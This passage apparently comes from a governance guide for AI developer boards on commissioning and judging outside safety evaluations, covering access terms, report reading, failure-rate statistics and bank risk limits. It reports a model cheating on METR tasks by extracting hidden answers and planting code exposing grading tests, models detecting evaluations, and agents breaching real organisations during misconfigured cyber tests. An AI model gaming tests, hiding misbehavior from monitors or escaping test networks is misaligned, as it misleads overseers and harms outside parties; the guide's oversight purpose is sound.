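| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and staff |
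| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Versions of the model saved during the run, records of its behavior and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough to reveal deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |
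| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to find and fix unwanted behavior | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own software |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results the developer wants, but it can accidentally reward cheating. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

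A committee shouldn't treat the four as equally independent. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi reasonably says this looks like contract work. The Information reportedly found that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The work could be valuable, but a board that needs somebody to check its engineers should count Goodfire as extra engineering help.

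Apollo has a milder version of the same problem. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it has already worked with OpenAI to stress-test training designed to prevent scheming, and will now assess whether training encourages subversion. Finding flaws in a method is different from designing it, and this experience probably makes Apollo better at the job. The committee should still ask whether any method under review includes changes that Apollo recommended, and if so, have someone else assess those changes.

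### The terms that decide independence

OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover scoping, on-site security, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The details differ between assessors, and some let OpenAI make decisions that a safety committee could make instead.

An evaluator often learns what it needs only after it starts. Transluce, a nonprofit, may ask for more access during its six-week assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Within those, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, Mother Jones reported. Mother Jones left out OpenAI's promise not to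 withhold data merely because it could be unfavorable, which appears in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a summary of a TechCrunch report.

OpenAI still judges whether one of the grounds applies. A board could give that judgement to its safety committee. Management could propose narrowing the scope or withholding a record, but only the committee could approve the restriction, in writing, and the evaluator could mention it in the report.

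OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

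The attestation rule has a good purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeat a rumor. But the requirement to involve OpenAI will probably deter the employees with the most serious concerns. The committee's technical adviser could also take an employee's account in confidence and pass the substance to the evaluator.

OpenAI can screen the people Transluce sends for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate reasons, but a developer could also use screening to keep out the most persistent tester, so management should have to give the committee a reason for each rejection. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods. A committee negotiating its own contract should specify how long these last and whether they apply to the whole team or only its leader.

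Publication terms have improved since 2025. The contract excerpts OpenAI released that year required testers to get written approval before publishing anything. They also made findings from unreleased models and the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester couldn't freely describe the conditions it had worked under. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers likewise approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

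The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the nonprofits couldn't disclose what it removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Apollo's new terms are clearly better. Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Claims that OpenAI can suppress bad findings therefore overstate its rights over Apollo's work. Readers might still see a serious conclusion with little of the evidence for it, and would have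 to trust Apollo.

Transluce also has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction could hide more than any redaction, because internal models may be the newest and least tested. If Transluce found that one of these models deceives its users, it couldn't include the finding in its public report.

However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee has a part in at least one of the four assessments. Its members may be the only people outside Transluce and the company's management to see the complete findings. They need time and technical help to use them well.

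Developers need time to fix a flaw before an evaluator describes it publicly, and OpenAI's principles for outside assessments provide for this. Without a deadline, a developer could delay publication for as long as the repair is unfinished. The committee could allow 45 days and then let the evaluator publish the finding without the details an attacker would need.

The contract should also cover disagreements about the conclusions. Management can publish a reply beside the report but shouldn't be able to edit the report. A tester who disagrees with the rest of the team should be able to attach a short dissent, which the committee receives even if the evaluator leaves it out of the public version.

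These rights protect little if management can end the contract after the first serious finding. Only the committee should be able to end it early, for stated reasons such as a security breach. The evaluator should keep the right to deliver its findings so far and to say publicly that the work stopped early.

In a dispute, Transluce first contacts a designated person at OpenAI. It can then escalate to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and if that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. This gives the evaluator a way around management, but the process is slow for a short assignment. Two weeks of discussion with executives would use up a third of Transluce's pilot. A committee could let its evaluator call the chair from the first day and promise to decide any access dispute within two working days.

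### Employee-like access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September 2026 that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. Many safety researchers think the November pilot falls far short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

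METR had asked for more in October, saying that independent experiments would ideally involve access to code and systems comparable to an employee's, including training code. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". This secondhand account is much more negative than Apollo's own announcement, so it would be worth asking Apollo what changed.

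OpenAI replied that it gives the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for the safety claims under review. It expects to deepen these relationships and to help establish best practices for the industry. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees OpenAI hasn't already approved. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but haven't settled the details.

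The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to employee-level access. But evaluators don't need that much access for every question. Transluce can probably judge whether an alignment test is any good without reading staff messages. Limited access is a bigger problem for Apollo's claim that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, because evaluators might learn from an employee or an old Slack conversation about an incident that no monitoring system recorded.

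OpenAI's pilot also differs from the continuous assessments that researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI recommend in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. Those assessments would cover alignment, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and the agents' security controls and permissions, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The pilot touches on all of alignment's main stages, but through separate projects that last weeks or months. A committee could ask for quarterly reports now, even if the evaluator's staff are not there continuously.

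Anthropic's program is also new. Accenture is its first embedded evaluator, and METR assessed the company in November. Boise State Public Radio mentions a recent report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development. The report has raised concern that companies are close to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. So outside scrutiny of Anthropic seems to have produced at least one uncomfortable public finding, whereas OpenAI's four assessors have only just begun. Anthropic pledged employee-level access, which was stronger than OpenAI's November terms, but its committee still has to check that the contracts provide that access.

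### The October dismissals

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to help them, and a dispute at OpenAI may have made employees more cautious. In early October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Talking to METR was his job, he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired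 OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the researchers told OpenAI's safety leadership in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also warned that the firings had discouraged former colleagues from speaking openly.

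OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company described a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

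Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. But the public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right, since OpenAI hasn't published its investigation and the researchers say they never received specific accusations. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, but its scope was narrower than METR wanted.

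The letter was addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, and the committee could read the investigation file and question both sides. A future contract could also make such disputes less likely by listing the records that employees may share with the evaluator. For anything else, an employee would ask a named person and get an answer within one working day. The contract would bar management from punishing anyone who followed this procedure. If management removed the evaluator's main contact for any reason, it would tell the committee the same day and name a replacement. These terms would protect trade secrets and honest employees whichever side is right about the dismissals.

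### When the evaluator causes the harm

AI companies worry that an outside evaluator's staff could take confidential information to rivals. As a precaution when METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring, someone accompanied the two researchers on site, and they used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

Cybersecurity tests carry a more immediate danger. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. An ITPro headline names the AI testing firm Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" behind incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Irregular was an established contractor, and OpenAI had cited the firm's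 assessment of GPT-5 as an example of published outside work, so hiring an experienced firm evidently isn't enough protection.

In tests like these, the evaluator tells an agent to break into a practice target. If the practice network has an overlooked connection to the internet, the agent can reach real companies and may treat them as part of the exercise. The contractor may have made the mistake, but the developer supplied a model able to exploit it and could have checked the network for internet access.

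The Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators take a similar view in their June 2023 *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which states that a bank remains responsible for work it hands to an outside firm. The guidance covers planning, background checks, the contract, monitoring and termination, and calls for closer oversight of critical activities. It suggests that contracts cover topics such as audit rights, notice of security breaches, subcontractors, insurance and liability. The guidance applies only to banks and isn't binding, but its list of contract topics is a good starting point for a committee.

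For Tern's test of the AI agent, the committee could require the following:

- Before the first run and after every change to the practice network, someone who didn't build it tries to reach the internet from inside. Testing starts only if every attempt fails.
- Practice targets don't use the names or addresses of real organisations.
- Any connection to an outside system automatically stops all runs. The developer's head of security and Tern's lead must both agree before testing resumes, and if an agent reached a real organisation, the committee's chair must agree too.
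- Tern tells the developer about such a connection within two hours, and the developer tells the committee's chair within a day. The developer warns any affected organisation as soon as it can identify it.
- Tern keeps the logs, lets the developer inspect its setup at any time, and holds subcontractors to the same terms.

The isolation check might take a day each time, and false alarms will sometimes interrupt a good test. If the contract gives Tern 20 working days of testing, this lost time shouldn't count toward them, or Tern would have a reason to skip the checks.

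Liability is harder to arrange. If the agent escaped and caused $20 million of damage, Tern couldn't cover it, since it is doing the work for $400,000. A contract that made the evaluator responsible for everything would also drive away most small evaluators. The developer could pay for an insurance policy covering Tern's mistakes up to, say, $5 million, and accept responsibility for anything above that unless Tern deliberately ignored the rules. The contract should also state that Tern owes the developer nothing for losses caused by an accurate finding. Otherwise, a developer whose launch failed after an unfavorable report could threaten to sue, and that risk could influence what Tern writes.

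## Judging the evaluator's report

It makes sense for a director to start reading an evaluator's report with the conditions of the test, because the results mean little until the director knows how the evaluator got them. The director should read the summary last, since it is often the part management has discussed most.

### An order of reading

Suppose Tern, the fictional nonprofit, has finished testing whether someone with ordinary IT skills could use an AI agent to take over a company's network. A director without technical training could read its report with these questions in mind:

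1. What did Tern test? Look for the exact model version, the safeguards in place, and the result that would have counted against the claim.
2. What did it leave out? Look for products, languages, kinds of attacker and types of harm that nobody tried.
3. How hard did it try? Look for the number of testers and days, the tools they had, and any access the developer refused.
4. How uncertain is the result? Look for the number of runs, and for a range as well as a single figure.
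5. What did management change? Compare the drafts and ask who requested each change.
6. What would alter the conclusion? Look for a finding or event that would make Tern withdraw it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) contains a reporting checklist that covers most of these questions. The checklist is for developers' own reports on chemical and biological tests, so it has no question about what management changed. It includes questions about whether people disagreed about the results and how long they had to interpret them before release. It grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test could still get full marks.

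Directors will often have to ask for missing information. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems, written by developers and outside organisations between 2023 and 2025. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports' descriptions averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the developer had chosen and paid them. Newer reports may be better, since the AEF-1 standard for evaluators came later.

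The summary may also claim more than the test supports. In February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second figure is more uncertain, because another set of questions might have given a different result. Similarly, an evaluator who writes "the agent resists attacks" after it resisted 300 test attacks is also predicting how it would respond to attacks that nobody has tried.

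Findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If Tern tested the 1 March version and management changed the model on 9 March, the committee may have a sound report on a version that nobody will use.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

A report of no failures doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. If the agent fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators usually look for the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%.

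If an agent completes 60 runs without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 4.9%. An agent with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. Showing a rate under 1% takes 299 clean runs, which is why Tern's contract called for 300.

| Independent runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures per million uses at that rate |
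|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The middle column is an upper limit. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, which can make a clean report look better than it is. After 20 clean runs the limit is 14%, but after 10 failures in 1,000 runs it is only about 1.7%. The second report is much better evidence of a low failure rate, though most directors would probably prefer the clean one.

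If Tern had one success in 300 attempts, the limit would rise from 1% to about 1.6%. Tern would need 473 attempts with only one success to bring the limit back under 1%.

When a side effect doesn't appear in a drug trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A committee could ask the same about an AI test, because even a thousand runs without a reported failure are no help if nobody would have noticed one.

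Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They mention OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model tried to get around a review of its actions in 0.0% of samples. A director who sees such a figure should ask how many samples there were.

In one example, researchers trained a small model to avoid one kind of security mistake. In 2,000 runs each, the original and the retrained model typically made no such mistakes, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had helped.

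The paper also describes a method that requires less testing. The evaluator gradually reverses the effect of the safety training until failures become common, counts them, and uses that count to estimate the rate in the real model. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The evaluator needs both versions of the model and the probabilities each assigns to every possible next word or word fragment, so a developer would have to give it much deeper access than a customer gets.

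### Runs that aren't independent

The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, like rolls of a die, but Tern's 300 attempts probably aren't. Suppose its testers found 30 ways to attack the agent and tried each one 10 times. If a method fails the first time, it will probably fail the next nine times for the same reason, so the repeats add little information.

Survey researchers use a formula for this, and *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in AI models, recommends it for AI tests too. The formula divides the number of runs by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated runs to 1 for identical ones. With 10 runs per method and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so Tern's 300 runs count as about 55 independent runs. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% back to more than 5%.

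Tern also can't estimate ρ from a perfectly clean result, because the outcomes don't vary. It would have to estimate ρ from other tests or assume a cautious value. The committee can instead ask how many distinct attacks there were and use that number as the worst-case sample size. Thirty attacks would give a limit of 9.5%.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) analyzed a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the margin of error about three times as large, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions.

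Some reports also use a formula for the margin of error that multiplies the failure rate by the success rate. When there are no failures, it gives a misleading margin of zero, so a report could print "0% ± 0%" after only 20 runs. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this type of formula for fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Tests and real use

Failures tend to cluster in particular kinds of requests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found such patterns in three small models solving school maths problems. Suppose a safeguard fails only on requests in one rare language, which make up 1% of traffic, and fails on half of those. The average failure rate is 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 requests would contain no failures 22% of the time, but an attacker who knew about the weakness would need about two tries to get past the safeguard.

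Attackers can also try repeatedly. If an attack works 2% of the time, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators who run each question only once may miss such an attack. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for one small Meta model, a single run gave a different verdict from the majority of 20 runs on about 7.5% of prompts.

Ordinary use may differ from the test in less dramatic ways, such as longer sessions, messier instructions and other software. In comments to NIST, Princeton University researchers drew on more than 500 test runs of 14 frontier models. They wrote that their preliminary findings were consistent with field reports of a gap between AI agents' test scores and their performance in real use. A director could ask Tern to name the three biggest differences between its practice network and a real customer's, and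 say whether each makes an attack easier or harder.

### Weak attempts and models that recognise a test

More runs can't make up for poor elicitation. If Tern's testers had used only attacks they found online, 300 clean runs would show that those attacks don't work, but would show little about what a more determined attacker could do.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the ten governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that evaluators may seriously misjudge a model if they elicit its abilities poorly. Better instructions, more attempts or more computing power can improve its results. The guide cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks with a larger budget. A model may also do badly because its safeguards made it refuse the task, or because the evaluator was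 running a faulty copy of it.

Directors can check for some of this by asking two questions. Did the model do as well in Tern's tests as in the developer's own? If it did worse, Tern should explain why. Were Tern's attacks still getting better in the final week of testing? If so, Tern ran out of time before it found out what the agent could do.

Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. During 2025 and 2026, evaluators repeatedly saw models write in their reasoning that a task looked artificial or might be an evaluation. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested that June, reasoned a lot about the test environment. The governments' guide adds that a model may detect a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure that.

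Evaluators can at least report separate results for runs in which the model writes that it may be in a test. Suppose a model writes this in 200 of 300 runs and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 4 of the other 100. The overall rate is 1.3%, but 4% is probably closer to what customers would see, unless the two groups of tasks differed in some other way.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

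METR wanted to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts, not how long the model keeps running.

The model cheated too much for METR to get a good estimate, because the result depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also submitted unfinished work with hidden code that exposed the tests METR would use to grade it.

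| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

Each way of scoring the cheating is defensible but has a problem. Counting it as failure makes sense because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but the model might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Excluding the cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a loophole is itself a worrying skill. METR considered none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

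If a committee had set a limit of 24 hours, an executive could truthfully tell it that METR's standard method gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. The directors would need to see the other two estimates and the range of 5 to 40 hours to know that the test hadn't established whether the limit was exceeded.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the best existing models. It also didn't believe that Sol had reached "Critical", the top level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework. It based these judgements on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgements may well be right, but a director should know that some of the evidence for them came from the developer.

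OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days later, stated that Sol didn't reach even the lower "High" level for self-improvement. METR's conclusion was about the Critical level, so directors would need other evidence for OpenAI's stronger claim.

METR also found the model's open misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents of this kind and would probably have noticed worse ones too. A future model that misbehaved much less might worry METR more, because it could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. So if the next report describes much less misbehavior, the committee should ask whether the model has improved or just become harder to catch.

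### Challenging the report

The committee needs enough time to question the report before a release. Ten working days is a reasonable minimum for a long report. If it arrives on Thursday for a launch on Monday, the directors can do little more than read it.

Tern should first present its findings to the committee without management in the room. Asking about events is better than asking about pressure, which evaluators may not notice. The committee could ask what Tern requested and did not get, which sentence took longest to settle with management, and where Tern would look if it had another 20 days.

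The committee's technical adviser should read the full report and a sample of the logs before hearing management's view. The adviser can then write two pages in plain language on which conclusions the tests support, which they don't, and where another expert might disagree.

A board can learn the most by comparing the evaluator's first draft with the final report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies get a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and that boards receive the full, unredacted report. An adviser can sort the changes between drafts into factual corrections, edits to protect confidential information, and changes to a conclusion or its tone. Changes to conclusions need a written explanation, since a bank once persuaded PwC to soften a report that regulators would rely on.

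Suppose Tern's first draft reports 2 takeovers in 300 attempts, and its final version reports none in 298 valid attempts. Tern dropped the two takeover runs after management pointed out that the practice network had a faulty setting. Dropping them lowers the upper limit from 2.1% to 1% and reverses the conclusion, because the contract counts even a single takeover against the claim. The correction may be legitimate, but the adviser should check whether the other 298 runs had the same faulty setting. If they did, Tern has removed only the runs that went badly for the developer, and it should repeat the whole test.

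Hiring a second evaluator is the most expensive way to challenge a report and sometimes the best. If each team has a 64% chance of finding a flaw and they search independently, both will miss it only 13% of the time. If they use the same methods, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the figure could be as high as 36%. The committee should choose a second team that uses different methods and withhold the first team's conclusions until the second team has finished. To save money, the committee could ask the second team to repeat only the part of the test whose result could change the decision.

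If the teams disagree, averaging their results is usually a mistake. When one team can make the agent do something dangerous and the other can't, the first team has shown that the agent can do it. The committee should accept that result unless the logs show an error.

Management should reply to the report in writing. For each finding, it should state whether it agrees, give its evidence if it doesn't, and say who will fix the problem and by when. Tern should then get a few days to respond. This gives management a fair hearing and makes it harder for executives to dismiss a finding in conversation. If management says it has fixed a problem, the committee will want a retest.

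### Signs of a compromised report

Most signs that a report has lost its independence also have innocent explanations, so each one is a reason to check further.

| Sign | Possible innocent reason | What the committee can do |
|---|---|---|
| The tested version isn't the one going on sale | Engineers made a late repair | Get a list of every change and ask the evaluator which results still hold |
| The report claims no failures but gives no number of runs | Careless editing | Ask for the number of runs and of different attacks |
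| The evaluator changed the scoring or dropped runs after seeing results | The test had a real fault | Ask for the results under the old and new rules |
| Caveats disappear between drafts | They contained confidential details | Read the full version and the request for each change |
| The conclusion is broader than the tests | Someone oversimplified the summary | Ask which test supports each sentence |
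| The evaluator won't show its logs | They contain dangerous details | Let the adviser read them on a secure computer |
| The wording matches management's launch material | Both copied a standard description | Ask who wrote the passage first |

The most serious warning sign is probably a conclusion that changed without new evidence. Missing information about payment or access is a much weaker sign, because Staufer and colleagues found that most reports left it out.

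An evaluator that describes the limits of its work deserves some extra trust. METR disclosed in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, and the two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

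Alarming reports can be wrong too. An evaluator might exaggerate a flaw to attract attention or donors. The committee should ask for the same logs and run counts whether or not it likes the conclusion.

### Whether directors can judge this work

Some people will object that a board can't judge such reports. METR's specialists couldn't say with confidence what their own measurement meant, so a director who has no technical background and reads the report quickly is unlikely to do better. A director with a list of good questions may be more dangerous than one who admits ignorance, because the answers can create false confidence.

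The objection is partly right. Directors can't tell whether Tern's 30 attacks were clever, and checking the process won't reveal that a carefully documented test used weak methods. A board that relies on its own technical judgement will make mistakes.

But directors can judge much of what they need to without technical expertise. They can see whether the evaluator tested the version going on sale, whether it got the access it asked for, whether anyone dropped inconvenient runs, and whether two experts disagree. A director who knows nothing about software testing can notice that METR's highest estimate was more than 20 times its lowest. Audit committees similarly question the auditor without redoing the accounts.

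The committee's adviser can judge the report's technical quality, and a second evaluator can test the adviser's doubts. If the experts still disagree, the directors should treat the question as open and decide how much risk they are willing to take, rather than accept whichever answer allows the launch.

### When Delaware law protects a director who relies on an expert

H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance*, part of a law school casebook, explains that Delaware law doesn't expect directors to verify every detail themselves, but does require their reliance on others to be reasonable and in good faith.

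Under section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees or board committees. They can also rely on an outside expert if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence.

Shareholders find this protection hard to overcome. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Disney shareholders sued over the company's contract with Michael Ovitz, whom its chief executive had hired as president. The board had relied on a pay expert. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the shareholders had to allege specific facts showing that the directors relied on the expert in bad faith or with gross negligence. The Delaware Supreme Court said it would be enough, for example, if the directors had not really relied on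 the expert, if they were responsible for a careless choice of expert, or if the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. The directors eventually won.

No Delaware court appears to have applied section 141(e) to an AI safety evaluation, but its conditions suggest that one weak point for a board would be the choice of evaluator. An executive may choose the expert on the company's behalf, so directors don't automatically lose protection if management picked Tern. Their position is weaker if they knew that the executive's bonus depended on the launch date and never asked how Tern got the job.

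A 2014 case about Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, shows the risk of relying on an adviser with a conflict of interest. The bank advising the company's board on a sale also hoped to earn fees by lending to the buyer, and the court found that the directors had not overseen the bank properly. Skadden (2014), a law firm, wrote that the decision also revealed a gap in section 141(e)'s protection, even for conscientious directors. A safety committee can reduce this risk by choosing the evaluator itself and keeping the written record of its choice.

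Directors get much less protection from relying on an expert's opinion when it falls outside the expert's field or goes beyond what the expert tested. If Tern tested only cyberattacks, for example, directors can't reasonably rely on its report to conclude that the agent won't help someone make a biological weapon.

Directors face the most personal risk when they ignore warnings. Suppose Tern's lead tester tells the chair in private that the team had too little time to test the final version. The chair says nothing to the other directors and votes for release because the report found no failures. After that warning, the chair would struggle to claim good-faith reliance on the report. Many Delaware companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but a charter can't do so for bad faith.

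Directors don't have to follow the expert's advice. If the committee disagrees with Tern, it can record which finding it rejects, what evidence it relied on instead, and what Tern said in reply.

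## Setting risk tolerances and noticing when they are exceeded

When Tern, the fictional nonprofit, tests an AI agent, it counts a single network takeover in 300 attempts against the developer's claim. A developer needs similar limits for each of its serious risks, and rules on who must be told when it exceeds one. Large US banks have had to write both for more than a decade. In two of the best-documented bank failures, the bank exceeded its limits and then came back within them only on paper.

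### How banks turn risk appetite into limits

The Financial Stability Board (2013), which coordinates financial regulators from large economies, published principles on risk appetite after the 2008 financial crisis. Its definition, as the risk management writer Norman Marks quotes it, says a firm should accept only risk "within its risk capacity". Risk capacity is the most risk a firm could bear without breaking its regulators' rules or running out of money. A bank that could survive a loss of $10 billion might accept the risk of losing $6 billion and keep the rest as a cushion. In a draft released in July 2013, the Financial Stability Board asked for a risk appetite statement that staff could act on, numerical limits, and clear roles for directors, executives and business units.

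The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted more detailed guidelines in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The current OCC text describes a chain that runs from the boardroom to the trading desk:

1. The board or its risk committee approves a written risk appetite statement at least once a year. The statement explains in words how the bank accepts risks that are hard to quantify, and it sets numerical limits on others. The limits include a buffer, so that the bank starts cutting risk before it is in danger.
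2. The bank gives its business units their own limits. If every unit used its full limit at once, the bank as a whole should still be within the limits that the board approved.
3. An independent risk department monitors the limits. It hears from the units at least quarterly and reports to the board at least quarterly, or more often if the risks change quickly.
4. Staff identify breaches and grade them by how badly each could hurt the bank.
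5. The bank follows its own written protocol on when and how to tell the board, the unit's managers, the risk department, internal audit and the OCC. Someone explains in writing how the bank has fixed the breach or will fix it. The consequences for those responsible depend on how large the breach was and how often it has happened.

The guidelines don't set a deadline in hours or days for the fifth step, so a bank can choose a slow one.

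The third step depends on whether the head of the risk department can displease business executives without being punished for it. Under the guidelines, this person sits one level below the chief executive, has unrestricted access to the board, and doesn't report to anyone who runs a business unit. The board or its risk committee approves the person's appointment, pay and dismissal. The department also has to tell the board when its view of a risk differs significantly from the chief executive's. A developer's safety committee could demand the same for whoever monitors the safety limits.

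The OCC now thinks these rules are too heavy for most of the banks they cover. In a proposal in the Federal Register (2025), it criticised their "extreme prescriptiveness" and suggested raising the threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) estimates that this would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, while Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* reports a drop from 31 organisations to five. The threshold was still $50 billion in late August 2026. The only recent change to the guidelines was a small one in April, when an OCC (2026) rule removed reputation risk from the risks that the OCC (2023) text said a bank should manage.

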